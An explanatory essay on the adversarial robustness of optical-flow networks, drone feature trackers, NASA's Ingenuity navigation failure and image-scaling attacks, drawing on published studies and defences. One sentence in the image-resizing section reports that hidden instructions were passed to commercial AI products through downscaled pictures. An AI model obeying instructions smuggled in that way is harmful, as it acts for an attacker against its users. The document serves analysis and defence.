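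Ranjan and colleagues blamed the encoder–decoder design and concluded that classical ideas such as pyramids and correlation make networks more robust. (They had some stake in this, since members of the team had designed SpyNet and Back2Future.)

### Were the classical methods robust?

The universal patch changed LDOF's error by 0% and EpicFlow's by 3%. But it also changed PWC-Net's error by 0%, although Ranjan and colleagues had computed the patch partly against PWC-Net. Patches of roughly similar size computed against PWC-Net alone raised its error by 4% to 7%, so the universal patch results understate the error that even this kind of attack could cause.

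Ranjan and colleagues never computed a patch against LDOF or EpicFlow, so they tested both methods only with transferred attacks. The universal patch was close to a direct attack on FlowNetC, because it was computed using FlowNet2, which contains a version of FlowNetC.

The classical methods' one clear advantage was that they were more accurate than any of the networks before the patch was added. The networks had not trained on KITTI's road scenes.

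Classical flow is hard to attack directly, partly because its gradients are hard to compute. In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) tried to alter videos so that software would mislabel the action in them, such as archery or typing. The software calculates optical flow and passes it to a network that names the action. Two classical flow methods, TV-L1 and Farneback, were too hard to differentiate, so the researchers trained FlowNet2 to imitate TV-L1 and used FlowNet2's gradients to compute the attack. They report that the altered videos also fooled systems that used the classical methods.

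This suggests that classical flow doesn't reliably filter out adversarial noise. It is weaker evidence of how inaccurate the flow itself became, because a neural network classified the action in every case and may have reacted to small errors in the flow. Derivatives that are hard to work with are also a weak defence, as the attack on the Viola–Jones detector showed.

The clearest direct attack on a classical flow method didn't need derivatives. In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016), Davidson, Wu and colleagues attacked the Lucas–Kanade method on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter. The drone's software picks out corners on the ground and uses Lucas–Kanade to measure how far they shift between frames, according to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). The controller treats any shift as drift and moves the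 drone to cancel it. The attackers projected a grid of laser light onto the ground, and the software accepted the grid as corners. They could then steer the drone by moving the grid. According to the survey, the attack worked from about 4 to 10 feet away.

This was a large change, and anyone nearby could have seen the grid. Lucas–Kanade tracked it correctly, but the system relied on the false assumption that whatever moves beneath a drone is the ground. A designer could have stated that assumption in a sentence and asked who might violate it. Davidson and colleagues did roughly that, since they describe their attack as relying on direct knowledge of how the sensor's algorithm works.

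They proposed RANSAC as a fix. This standard procedure fits a movement to a few randomly chosen points, repeats this many times, and keeps the movement that most points agree on. It should cope well when the false corners are a minority, but over a plain floor with few corners of its own, an attacker could presumably supply the majority. They also offered a weighted version, which they describe as more robust.

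### Finding the fault in FlowNetC

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found a mistake in the 2019 experiment. A network needs its input on the same scale as its training images. Ranjan and colleagues had scaled brightness to between −1 and 1, but FlowNetC and FlowNet2 had been trained on values from 0 to 1 with the average colour subtracted. Schrodi and colleagues measured the errors with both scalings, placing each patch where it did the most harm.

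| Network and input scaling, in Schrodi and colleagues' test | Error without a patch | Patch on 2.1% of the picture | Patch on 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, scaling used in 2019 | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, correct scaling | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, scaling used in 2019 | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2, correct scaling | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

With the scaling corrected, FlowNetC was still badly vulnerable, but the larger patch raised FlowNet2's error by only a third, so most of FlowNet2's earlier failure had come from the wrong scaling. FlowNetC was then the only badly vulnerable network, which is weak evidence against a whole family of designs.

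FlowNetS, another encoder–decoder network, was a counterexample. It is nearly the same as FlowNetC but has no correlation layer, and under attack its error rose only from 14.33 to 17.92.

The correlation layer in FlowNetC does the same job as classical matching. The network passes each frame through a few learned layers, which produce a list of numbers for every position. The correlation layer then compares a position in the first frame with nearby positions in the second by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high total suggests a match. The formula has no learned weights, so this is one of the most legible steps in the network.

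To test whether the correlation layer caused the failure, Schrodi and colleagues ran FlowNetC on pictures with a patch of random noise and saved the outputs of several of its parts. They then put an adversarial patch in the same place and ran the network again, replacing one part's output at a time with the saved output from the noise run. Replacing the correlation layer's output cut the average error from 25.95 to 12.67, not far above the 11.50 without any patch. Replacing the output of a side route that bypasses the correlation layer raised the error to 28.36.

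The patches contained fine repeating patterns, which suggests why the layer failed. Each position that FlowNetC compares has a receptive field of only 31 by 31 pixels, so the comparison uses nothing outside that square. Inside a larger repeating patch, these squares look much alike and each position matches many others about equally well, which is the aperture problem again. The later layers have to interpret these false matches, and they spread the errors into the surrounding picture. At the equivalent stage, the receptive field is 106 pixels wide in RAFT, a newer network, and 631 in PWC-Net, so their comparisons can include parts of the scene outside the patch.

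If this explanation was right, an attacker wouldn't need to optimise anything. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin black and white vertical stripes. In the worst position, a disc 102 pixels wide raised FlowNetC's error to 46.12, compared with 52.66 for an optimised patch of the same size. At 153 pixels, the stripes did as much damage as the optimised patch. Lower-contrast stripes did less damage, as did thicker stripes, which repeat fewer times within the receptive field.

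### The repair, and the same fault in reverse

Schrodi and colleagues then widened FlowNetC's receptive field from 31 to 103 pixels by using four small filters in a row, instead of one, at each level before the correlation layer. They also trained this version with RAFT's newer procedure, which could account for part of any improvement. But they also ran the reverse experiment, in which they gave RAFT the narrow early layers of FlowNetC, removed a separate part that supplies context, and trained the result in RAFT's usual way.

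| Network, with a striped disc 102 pixels wide | Receptive field at the first comparison | Error without the disc | Disc in a typical position | Disc in the worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| FlowNetC, repaired | 103 | 9.95 | 9.60 | 13.08 |
| RAFT | 106 | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| RAFT, deliberately weakened | 31 | 6.33 | 7.03 | 19.12 |
| PWC-Net | 631 | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 |

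(The disc sometimes lowers the error because the researchers count the area it covers as motionless, and the better networks estimate that correctly.)

In the worst position, the disc tripled the weakened RAFT's error, while the ordinary RAFT's rose by about half. This is good evidence that the design of the network before the comparison step matters, whatever the training procedure. The receptive field probably isn't the only factor, though. When RAFT had the narrow layers but kept its context part, its worst error was only 10.50. Among several versions of FlowNetC, a wider field generally reduced the damage, but versions with larger filters did worse than the trend.

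The repaired version also resisted attacks by other researchers. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) computed new patches and measured how much the flow changed outside them. The average change was 73.74 pixels for FlowNetC and 1.78 pixels for the repaired version.

Researchers used the aperture problem, a concept from classical vision, to explain a failure in a learned network, predict a simpler attack on it and find a repair that worked. None of the earlier cases in hand-engineered vision went as well. But the concept did not help anyone foresee the failure. Brox had co-written both LDOF and FlowNetC, so at least one of the network's designers surely knew about the aperture problem, and the first published explanation of the attack was still wrong. The fault appeared at a fixed, hand-written step, but the researchers removed it by changing the learned layers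 before that step, which shows that faults in legible parts can depend on the less legible parts around them.

Schrodi and colleagues did not try their stripes on LDOF or EpicFlow. In principle, these methods should face the same ambiguity, because when stripes move by exactly one spacing, an estimate of zero motion satisfies brightness constancy as well as the true motion does. A stationary patch would hardly expose this, since zero motion is then the right answer. A striped sign that shifts by nearly one spacing between frames would test the classical methods more fairly.

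### Changes to the whole picture

Widening the receptive field fixed the problem with patches, but it didn't make the networks secure. Schrodi and colleagues also altered whole frames, changing each pixel by at most 2% of the brightness range. With direct access to the network and the frames, they could push its output towards almost any flow they chose. In one demonstration, they made the flow field for a street scene show the number 42. The attack worked on the repaired FlowNetC, RAFT and PWC-Net. PWC-Net's 0% under the universal patch therefore didn't indicate how it would respond to a stronger direct attack, and LDOF's 0% may be equally uninformative.

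This attack would be difficult to carry out on a moving car, because the attacker must compute the change for the particular frames the camera is recording. Schrodi and colleagues looked for a single faint pattern that would work on any frames, but found none that seriously lowered accuracy. Stronger patterns did lower it, but people could see them.

Training networks on attacked frames also made them more resistant. The researchers say this had little effect on ordinary accuracy for RAFT and PWC-Net, but in their own results RAFT's error on unaltered frames rose from 5.47 to 5.96 after training against the weakest attack, and to 10.15 after training against the strongest.

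*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) introduced a stronger attack that alters the whole picture but keeps the total change within a chosen limit, so that researchers can compare networks fairly. It described attacks on optical flow as a very recent field with only two examples, although Davidson and colleagues had steered drones by attacking Lucas–Kanade six years earlier.

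### Filters that made things worse

Another possible defence is to find a patch and remove it before the network calculates the flow. Scheurer and colleagues tested two hand-engineered filters that do this. Both flag areas with unusually sharp changes in brightness, which adversarial patches tend to have. One then darkens these areas, and the other repaints them using the surrounding colours.

The filters reduced the damage to the original FlowNetC from 73.74 pixels to 3.75 and 4.66. When the researchers designed patches to account for each filter, the damage rose to 23.36 and 55.26. For the other six networks, the filters made the results worse even against ordinary patches. RAFT's flow, for example, changed by 0.33 pixels without a filter and by about 1.4 with either one.

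The filters also damaged pictures without a patch, because street scenes are full of sharp edges. RAFT's error on ordinary frames more than doubled, from 0.63 to 1.42 with one filter and 1.36 with the other. This damage partly explains why the filtered networks seemed less robust. Scheurer and colleagues compared each filtered network's output with and without a patch, and a patch full of sharp edges could divert the filter from the rest of the scene. This changed the flow a lot but made it more accurate in large areas. A plain checkerboard had the same effect, changing the filtered RAFT's flow by about 1.5 pixels and the unfiltered one's by only 0.19.

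These filters are easy to understand, and their designers could have checked how many harmless edges they would remove from a street scene. Earlier tests had measured whether the filters helped software recognise actions, but had not separately measured their effect on optical flow.

### Rain, snow and bad exposures

Ordinary image damage can make flow networks fail as badly as deliberate attacks do. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) applied 20 kinds of damage, including blur, noise, compression and weather, to computer-generated video. It tested nine networks and measured the average change in their estimated flow, in pixels.

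| Network tested by Oei and colleagues | Altered brightness | Random (Gaussian) noise | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.21 | 1.49 | 8.54 | 16.73 |
| GMFlow | 0.33 | 4.70 | 3.60 | 8.60 |
| RAFT | 0.92 | 7.43 | 7.16 | 42.41 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 39.79 | 63.71 |
| PWC-Net | 1.04 | 2.79 | 39.73 | 40.18 |

The universal patch had not affected PWC-Net, but rain and snow each changed its flow by about 40 pixels. These frames differ from KITTI's, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. FlowNet2 had the worst result in rain but the best with noise. A network's resistance to one kind of disturbance is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another.

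What counts as an error in rain depends partly on how the correct flow is defined, because raindrops move too. A car needs the motion of the road behind the drops, whereas a film editor might want the motion of the drops. Oei and colleagues found that the more accurate networks kept their errors close to the drops and snowflakes, while the less accurate ones spread them into the background, much as FlowNetC did with the patch.

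Their measure rewards stability, so a network that gave the same answer for every video would get a perfect score. In *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured both the change in the output and the loss of accuracy. They applied 24 kinds of damage to real video, at five levels of severity, and tested 33 versions of 17 methods. Losing local detail, for example through heavy compression or droplets on the lens, generally did more harm than fog or altered colours, which affect the whole picture. Extra training on KITTI's road scenes did not always make a network more robust on damaged versions of similar scenes.

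All nine methods in RobustSpring are networks, so its results don't show how LDOF or EpicFlow would perform in rain. Some of Yi and colleagues' tests would be hard for a simple classical method, especially those that overexpose only one of the two frames, as can happen when a car leaves a tunnel. This breaks brightness constancy, and a method that relies on it will output some false motion. Designers of classical methods had already worked on this weakness. Inkawhich and colleagues describe TV-L1 as more robust to changes in lighting than Farneback, an older classical method.

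## Navigation by tracked features: the last flight of NASA's Mars helicopter

Ingenuity, a 1.8-kilogram helicopter from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), was the first aircraft to fly on another planet. To steer, it tracked pebbles and other details on the ground with the Lucas–Kanade method. Attackers had used laser light to mislead this kind of optical flow on small drones. On 18 January 2024, after almost three years of flights, Ingenuity hit a sand ripple while moving sideways and its rotor blades broke. The sand probably had too few details to track. Nobody had attacked the helicopter, and its designers had known from the start that its vision system needed textured ground.

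### How Ingenuity measured its own movement

A radio signal can take about 15 minutes to reach Mars, so Ingenuity had to fly itself. Mars also has no GPS and no strong magnetic field for a compass. Like most helicopters, Ingenuity would tip over without constant small corrections. Its software adjusted the blades 500 times a second, which required an up-to-date estimate of speed and tilt at all times.

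In *Flight Control System for NASA’s Mars Helicopter*, Grip, Lam and colleagues describe the helicopter's sensors, which were mostly ordinary parts made for phones and small drones. An inertial unit measured acceleration and rotation, a laser measured height above the ground, and a black-and-white camera pointing straight down took 30 pictures a second.

The helicopter could not navigate by its inertial unit alone. Software can add up accelerations to get speed, but it adds up the errors too. Suppose the helicopter leans by one degree while its software estimates that it is level. The rotor then adds about 0.065 metres per second to its sideways speed every second, and the inertial unit does not detect this. After eight seconds the helicopter is drifting at about half a metre per second, the fastest sideways speed the landing gear had to withstand.

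The camera corrected this drift. The software took one picture as a base image and found corners with the FAST algorithm, which detects pixels that contrast with an unbroken arc of the pixels around them. It divided the image into nine tiles and kept up to 28 of the strongest corners in each, for a maximum of 252. Lucas–Kanade then tracked the small square around each corner through the following pictures. RANSAC, the voting procedure that Davidson and colleagues proposed as a defence for drones, discarded corners whose movement was inconsistent with the rest.

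To convert movement in pixels to metres, the software needed the distance to each corner. It took the height from the laser and assumed that all the corners lay on one plane with a known slope. Each pixel covered 3.6 thousandths of a radian, or about 4 centimetres of ground from a height of 12 metres (Delaune, 2021, slides for *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters*). The software chose a new base image every third of a second. At that height, if the corners shifted by 10 pixels in that time, the helicopter was moving at about 1.3 metres per second.

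An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for merging sensor readings, used the inertial unit to predict where each corner should appear, compared that with where the tracker had found it, and used the difference to correct the estimates of the helicopter's position, speed and tilt. The more uncertain the prediction was compared with the measurement, the larger the correction. Each step was legible, and an engineer could check it by hand.

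### Flight 72

Ingenuity's last flight was planned as a short vertical hop. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes how the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures, then started down 19 seconds after takeoff. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

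The helicopter came down 12 metres in 13 seconds, close to the original design's descent speed of 1 metre per second, so its vertical speed was probably about right. This is expected, because the laser measured height and did not need texture. Only the camera could keep the sideways speed accurate, and it seems to have been of little use for almost the whole descent.

Later photographs suggested that the helicopter was moving sideways fast when it touched down. In the scenario JPL considers most likely, it struck the slope of a ripple and suddenly pitched and rolled. This bent the spinning blades beyond their limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade came off at the root, and the resulting surge in power demand cut off the radio. Contact resumed the next day, but the pictures that revealed the damage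 did not arrive until six days after the flight.

JPL does not present this as certain. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot and the lead author of the design paper, said that "multiple scenarios are viable with the available data". SpaceNews reports that the team first suspected that the blades hit the ground, but dropped the idea after analysing how they broke. Fatigue, or unnoticed damage from the previous landing, might also have broken them just before touchdown. These doubts are mostly about the blades, and Grip was firmer about the navigation, giving the root cause as "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep slopes. In December 2024 JPL promised a full technical report within weeks, but NASA's *Ingenuity’s Hard Landing* still describes it as forthcoming.

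### A known limit

Engineers knew about the problem with sand before the crash. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) described Martian dunes so smooth that software that measures a rover's movement from pictures sometimes failed completely. A rover can turn its mast camera towards ground with more visible features, but Ingenuity's camera could only point down.

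Ingenuity's designers planned for five flights in 30 days over flat, pebbly ground. Grip and colleagues specified that terrain height should vary by no more than about 10% of flight height, and that the helicopter should land only in areas people had already inspected. They simulated 247 flights with varied ground textures and terrain rougher than they expected on Mars, and every landing stayed within the limits. They also flew the sensors outdoors on another drone. They concluded that the system "degrades gracefully and predictably" outside its normal range, and that the main effect was a less accurate position.

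This proved true of the flat-ground assumption. The estimated speed is proportional to the assumed distance to the ground, so if the ground is 10% closer than the software assumes, the speed is wrong by only about 10%. On its ninth flight, Ingenuity crossed sharp slopes that clearly broke the assumption. Delaune reports that its position estimate was off by 38.5 metres after a 625-metre flight, but its speed estimates remained accurate enough for it to fly smoothly.

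When the ground has little texture, the navigation system finds fewer corners to track and its estimate gets noisier. If it finds too few, it can't correct the estimate at all, so the error in speed can grow every second until the helicopter lands. Good performance over rough ground was therefore weak evidence about how the system would perform over smooth sand.

The team probably also found it hard to keep taking the original limits seriously when Ingenuity kept exceeding them safely. Delaune's slides compare the design with what the helicopter had done by December 2021, under the title "The Power of Margins".

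| | Design | Reached by December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flights | 5 | 16 |
| Greatest height | 5 m | 12 m |
| Longest distance | 300 m | 625 m |
| Longest flight | 90 s | 170 s |

Most of these margins had little to do with texture, so a helicopter that could fly farther than planned could not necessarily navigate over ground with fewer pebbles to track.

The warnings came late, on Flight 70 on 22 December 2023, when Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over. Its navigation system "was not designed for" such terrain, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). (The caption in NASA's version of the page mentions a "rough landing", which seems to mean Flight 72's.) Travis Brown, the chief engineer, said navigation was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70 but was still within past experience.

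On Flight 71, trouble with visual navigation triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity was moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second when it touched down, five times the design limit, but it was apparently undamaged. An uncorrected tilt error of three degrees would produce that speed in about 13 seconds, and Delaune lists tilt errors of up to about five degrees at the end of earlier flights.

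The emergency procedure could not help much with this kind of failure. Ingenuity had too little battery power to wait in the air, so it responded to any serious fault by landing immediately. Grip and colleagues acknowledged that this was risky because the ground below might be unsuitable. If the fault came from sand with no texture, the helicopter would have to land on that sand, just when it most needed an accurate estimate of its speed.

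By then the team had few good options. Ingenuity was sitting among the ripples and could only leave by taking off from them. It could not locate itself on a map, so engineers did this by hand between flights, using its pictures. Keeping the helicopter on the ground would have ended its flights, so a short hop to look around was a reasonable choice, although the team may not yet have known how fast the previous landing had been.

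The designers had foreseen this failure, and the crash happened because the helicopter flew outside the conditions they had set. The risk was probably acceptable for a cheap experiment that flew 72 times instead of the planned five. An aircraft with passengers would need some way to enforce those conditions, such as a rule to turn back when the number of tracked corners falls too low.

### The lost picture on Flight 6

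Ingenuity had survived an earlier fault in the same system. About 54 seconds into its sixth flight, in May 2021, a glitch lost one picture in delivery, and every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp. As Grip explains in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the filter was then comparing each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment, so it kept correcting errors that didn't exist. Ingenuity swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees, but it landed safely within about 5 metres of its target.

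Two design decisions helped save Ingenuity on Flight 6. The designers had left enough margin in the controls to tolerate timing errors. They had reason to expect such errors, because the navigation computer was a phone processor running a version of Linux that could not guarantee when it would finish a task. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore the camera for roughly the last metre of descent, partly in case the rotors kicked up dust. On Flight 6 this excluded the bad data, and the helicopter levelled off before touching down. This rule did not help on Flight 72, when the speed estimate was probably already wrong before the last metre.

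Grip used the data Ingenuity sent back to explain the fault, and wrote that the team would have to address the timing weakness. Ingenuity then flew 66 more times. Legibility made both failures easy to explain, but only the timing fault easy to repair. Correct timestamps work over any ground, whereas changing the code cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

### Attacks with false features

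An attacker can also give a tracker features that are not part of the ground, as Davidson and colleagues did with their laser grid. Ingenuity did something similar by accident, because its shadow moved across the ground with it. A tracker that follows the shadow's edge will measure almost no motion. RANSAC normally discarded the shadow's corners, but only while there were enough other corners to outnumber them. JPL's account does not suggest that the shadow caused the crash, but the shadow would be most likely to cause trouble over smooth sand, which has few other corners.

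Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) updated the attack by projecting moving video instead of a laser grid. They attacked ORB-SLAM3, a popular free program that builds a map from a camera's pictures and finds the camera's position in it. Like Ingenuity, it uses FAST corners. They projected black-and-white patterns that drifted steadily in one direction onto a screen about a metre in front of a stationary camera. After 30 seconds, the program's estimate of the camera's position had moved by up to 252 metres.

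An attacker can use a legible rule to choose a pattern. Irregular blotches produced about 10 million corner detections in 900 frames, while a checkerboard, which looks full of corners to a person, produced none. FAST requires at least nine consecutive pixels in a ring of 16 to differ from the centre. Where four squares of a checkerboard meet, the ring switches between black and white about every four pixels, so no run is long enough. Anyone who knows the rule could work this out on paper. But the attack didn't require the pattern with the most detections, since a third pattern with a seventh as many did about as much damage.

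Ebine and colleagues also simulated a drone flying through a warehouse towards a screen 12 metres wide. The false motion made the simulated drone steer downwards until it was about 70 metres below the floor where it had started, whereas a real drone would have crashed almost immediately.

The attack is seriously limited in practice because the attacker has to know the drone's route and the pattern generally has to fill a large part of its view. Ebine and colleagues attacked a system that relied on the camera alone, and they suggest adding an inertial unit and a laser sensor as a defence. Ingenuity had both, but they could not keep its estimate of sideways speed accurate through one short descent. The sensors would probably be more useful for detecting an attack. The false motion in the experiment averaged about 8 metres per second, and a drone would have to accelerate to reach that speed,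 so an inertial unit would measure the acceleration if the motion were real.

### Learned matching on low-texture ground

The accident investigation recommended improving navigation over terrain with few features. JPL had already been working on a successor that didn't need flat ground. The method Delaune presented in 2021 connects neighbouring corners into triangles and assumes only that each triangle is flat. This replaces the flat-ground assumption that had caused modest errors on Flight 9. But the method still depends on FAST corners and Lucas–Kanade tracking, so it would presumably have had trouble on Flight 72 too.

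Ingenuity's tracker compared squares of 11 by 11 pixels, so it had nothing to match in a square that showed only smooth sand. A neural network might find more usable detail in the same picture, because it can combine faint differences from across the whole image.

The best evidence comes from a related task, matching Ingenuity's pictures to a map made from orbit. In *A Map-based Localization System for Ingenuity using Deep Image Matching*, Georgakis, Pisanti and colleagues (2025) used 1,127 pictures from seven early flights, many of them over dunes or other low-texture ground, to compare a network called LoFTR with hand-engineered methods. These included SIFT keypoints and the Census transform, which compares the order of brightness among neighbouring pixels. They trained LoFTR further on simulated views of Mars, then adapted it with a few real pictures.

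| Method tested by Georgakis and colleagues | Position within 5 m | Position within 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Census (hand-engineered) | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| LoFTR, adapted with 30 pictures from one flight | 88.6% | 98.2% |
| LoFTR, adapted with 177 pictures from all seven | 89.4% | 99.8% |

The version adapted on one flight is the fairer test, because nearly all the pictures were new to it. On the two flights with the most difficult terrain, its lead over Census at 5 metres grew from 9.6 to 19.3 percentage points, though the network still struggled over a textureless part of one flight. SIFT hardly ever worked, mainly because the helicopter's pictures showed six to nine times as much detail as the map, so its failure is little evidence about the effect of texture.

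These results don't show that LoFTR would have saved Ingenuity, which crashed because of an error in speed, not position. If two position estimates taken ten seconds apart are each wrong by 2 metres, the speed calculated from them can be wrong by 0.4 metres per second, which is almost the landing limit. Georgakis and colleagues used only pictures taken from at least 8 metres up, so they did not test the last part of a descent. On a small computer that a robot might carry, LoFTR took about 0.6 seconds per pair of pictures, while Ingenuity's camera took a new picture every 0.03 seconds. Faster code would narrow that gap, and correcting a position on a map doesn't require such fast processing.

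Smooth ground may also make a network's errors harder to notice. LoFTR gives each match a confidence score, and 99.3% of matches scoring at least 0.9 fell within 5 pixels of the final alignment. But a few confident matches were wrong, which Georgakis and colleagues attribute to textureless or repetitive ground. Ingenuity's software, by contrast, could detect that its tracker had run out of corners by counting them. A more direct test of learned tracking would be to run a network on successive pictures from Flight 70 and measure how accurately it recovers the helicopter's speed.

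## Image resizing: an attack on the hand-written step before the network

Networks that replaced hand-engineered vision usually still depend on one hand-written step. Most accept pictures of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so ordinary library code first shrinks the much larger pictures that cameras take. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that an attacker can prepare a picture that looks like a sheep at full size but turns into a wolf when the software shrinks it. The network then correctly labels the shrunken picture as a wolf.

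This failure has a clear explanation, and fixes have existed since 2020. But in 2025, security researchers still used the failure to pass hidden instructions to commercial AI products.

### One pixel in 64

The simplest way to shrink a picture is the nearest-neighbour method. To make each side eight times shorter, it copies one pixel from every 8-by-8 block and ignores the other 63. A picture of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels has about 3.2 million pixels, and its shrunken copy has 50,176. An attacker who sets those 50,176 pixels, or 1.6% of the total, controls the network's entire input. A person looking at the full-size picture sees almost entirely the other 98.4%, which don't affect the network.

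The altered pixels can differ greatly from their neighbours and still be hard to notice because they are so thinly spread. If they typically change by 90 brightness levels, the root mean square change over the whole picture is 90 ÷ 8, or about 11 levels.

Other methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Bilinear resizing blends a few nearby pixels, and bicubic resizing blends more. The weights are fixed, so the operation is linear, which makes it easy to attack. Xiao and colleagues' program searched for the smallest change to the sheep picture that would make every pixel of the shrunken version match the corresponding wolf pixel to within 1% of the brightness range. They could work out the weights without reading the library's code, by shrinking a black picture with a white diagonal line and examining the result.

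The attack worked on the default resizing methods of three popular frameworks for building networks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Xiao and colleagues then tried it on image-recognition services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, without knowing how the services resized pictures. They considered 100 sizes and six methods, and tested four combinations with each picture, so they could check all 600 combinations with 150 pictures in a few minutes. They then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer every time, and Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of the pictures as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

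The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network, and a more robust network would not help, because the picture that reaches it shows a sheep. The same resizing code also runs in systems where errors are more dangerous. A sample self-driving network from the chip maker NVIDIA takes images of 200 by 66 pixels as input. Xiao and colleagues found that none of the cameras NVIDIA recommended produced that size, so developers who use the network unchanged have to resize the images. Attacking such a system would be harder, though, because an attacker can't set individual pixels in the images from a camera pointed at a road.

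### Gaps between the windows

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to two numbers. One is the scaling factor, which is how many times shorter each side becomes. The other is the kernel width, the width in pixels of the small window that the method averages to produce each new pixel. When a picture shrinks eightfold, the windows sit eight pixels apart. If each window is only two pixels wide, there are gaps between them, and whatever lies in the gaps has no effect. The share of pixels that can affect the result is at most

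(kernel width ÷ scaling factor)².

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries to find their kernel widths. For an eightfold reduction, these give the following upper limits:

| Resizing method | Share of pixels used by OpenCV and TensorFlow | Share used by Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 6.3% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 25% | 100% |
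| Area | 100% | 100% |

Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic windows as the scaling factor grows, so they always overlap. Area resizing gives every pixel in a block equal weight in all three libraries. At the time, the PyTorch framework defaulted to Pillow's bilinear method, which already offered good protection, while Caffe and TensorFlow defaulted to bilinear methods with narrow windows.

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 pairs of photographs, with scaling factors from 2 to 10. They left out area resizing at first, because the original attack doesn't work on it. The attack could make the shrunken picture pass for the target with all the other methods, although it failed for 13% of the pairs with Pillow's bilinear method. The methods differed mainly in how much the attacker had to alter the large picture. In a test with 36 people, participants usually missed the hidden picture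 with OpenCV and TensorFlow when the scaling factor was above 5, but they spotted it every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

A designer could have predicted the fault from the sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing. If samples are too far apart, a fine pattern can look like a different, coarse one, which is also why wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards in films. Pillow's developers had dealt with this, presumably to make small pictures look better. But according to Xiao and colleagues, the designers of common resizing methods assumed natural pictures and did not expect anyone to choose pixels maliciously. Lowe similarly designed SIFT's thresholds to cope with noise, and attackers later exploited them.

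### Two repairs, tested against informed attackers

The first repair is to use a method that reads every pixel, such as area resizing. The second keeps the vulnerable method but first filters the pixels it will read. The filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of those in a surrounding window, excluding any others that the method will read. A faster version uses a randomly chosen surrounding pixel instead of the median.

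Quiring and colleagues tested both repairs against attackers who knew exactly how the repairs worked. To control area resizing, an attacker has to change the average of a whole block of pixels. The researchers tried changing all the pixels a little and changing a few pixels a lot. Both strategies always produced the target after shrinking, but they largely erased the original picture, with a typical change of roughly 95 levels for the first and 118 for the second. Even when the attacker could choose the most suitable original for each target, the hidden picture was visible every time. A separate attack, designed to leave fewer traces against Pillow, failed on all 120 pairs with bilinear resizing. With bicubic resizing it succeeded on one of 120, and that picture had obvious traces of the target.

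The median filter blocked the attack until the attacker could rewrite about 40% of the pixels in each window, and rewriting 20% already left clear marks. When the filter was applied to unaltered pictures, the network's answer stayed correct about 99% of the time, and filtering took far less time than running the network. With the random filter, the answer stayed correct 89% to 98% of the time, depending on the resizing method.

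In all these tests, the attacker tried to hide a completely different picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, tried to hide only the faint pattern of an ordinary adversarial example, which makes the median easier to beat. Suppose a window holds the values 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. An attacker has to change three of the five pixels to raise the median from 100 to 200, but only one to raise it to 103.

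They attacked ResNet-50, a standard network, using only its final answers. They counted how often they could fool it while keeping the size of the change, adjusted for the size of the picture, within a fixed limit.

| Target of Gao and colleagues' attack | Success after 10,000 queries | Success after 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Network with unprotected resizing | 74.0% | 90.0% |
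| Network with resizing and the median filter | 39.2% | 67.0% |

The median filter removed most, but not all, of the advantage that resizing gave the attacker. Gao and colleagues found no remaining advantage with the random filter, even when they had full access to the system. They explain that a random choice makes every pixel in the window count equally on average, so the attacker has no neglected pixels to hide changes in. Neither filter protects the network from adversarial examples in general. At best, a filter returns the attacker to the success rate in the first row.

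Gao and colleagues also got past three detectors that look for signs of a hidden picture, because a faint pattern leaves few signs. Quiring, Müller and Rieck later reported in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that attacks on the entire shrunken picture can be detected reliably, even when the attacker adapts to the detector. But detection is only a partial fix, because a system that rejects a picture still has to decide what to do without it.

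### Broken defences for learned networks

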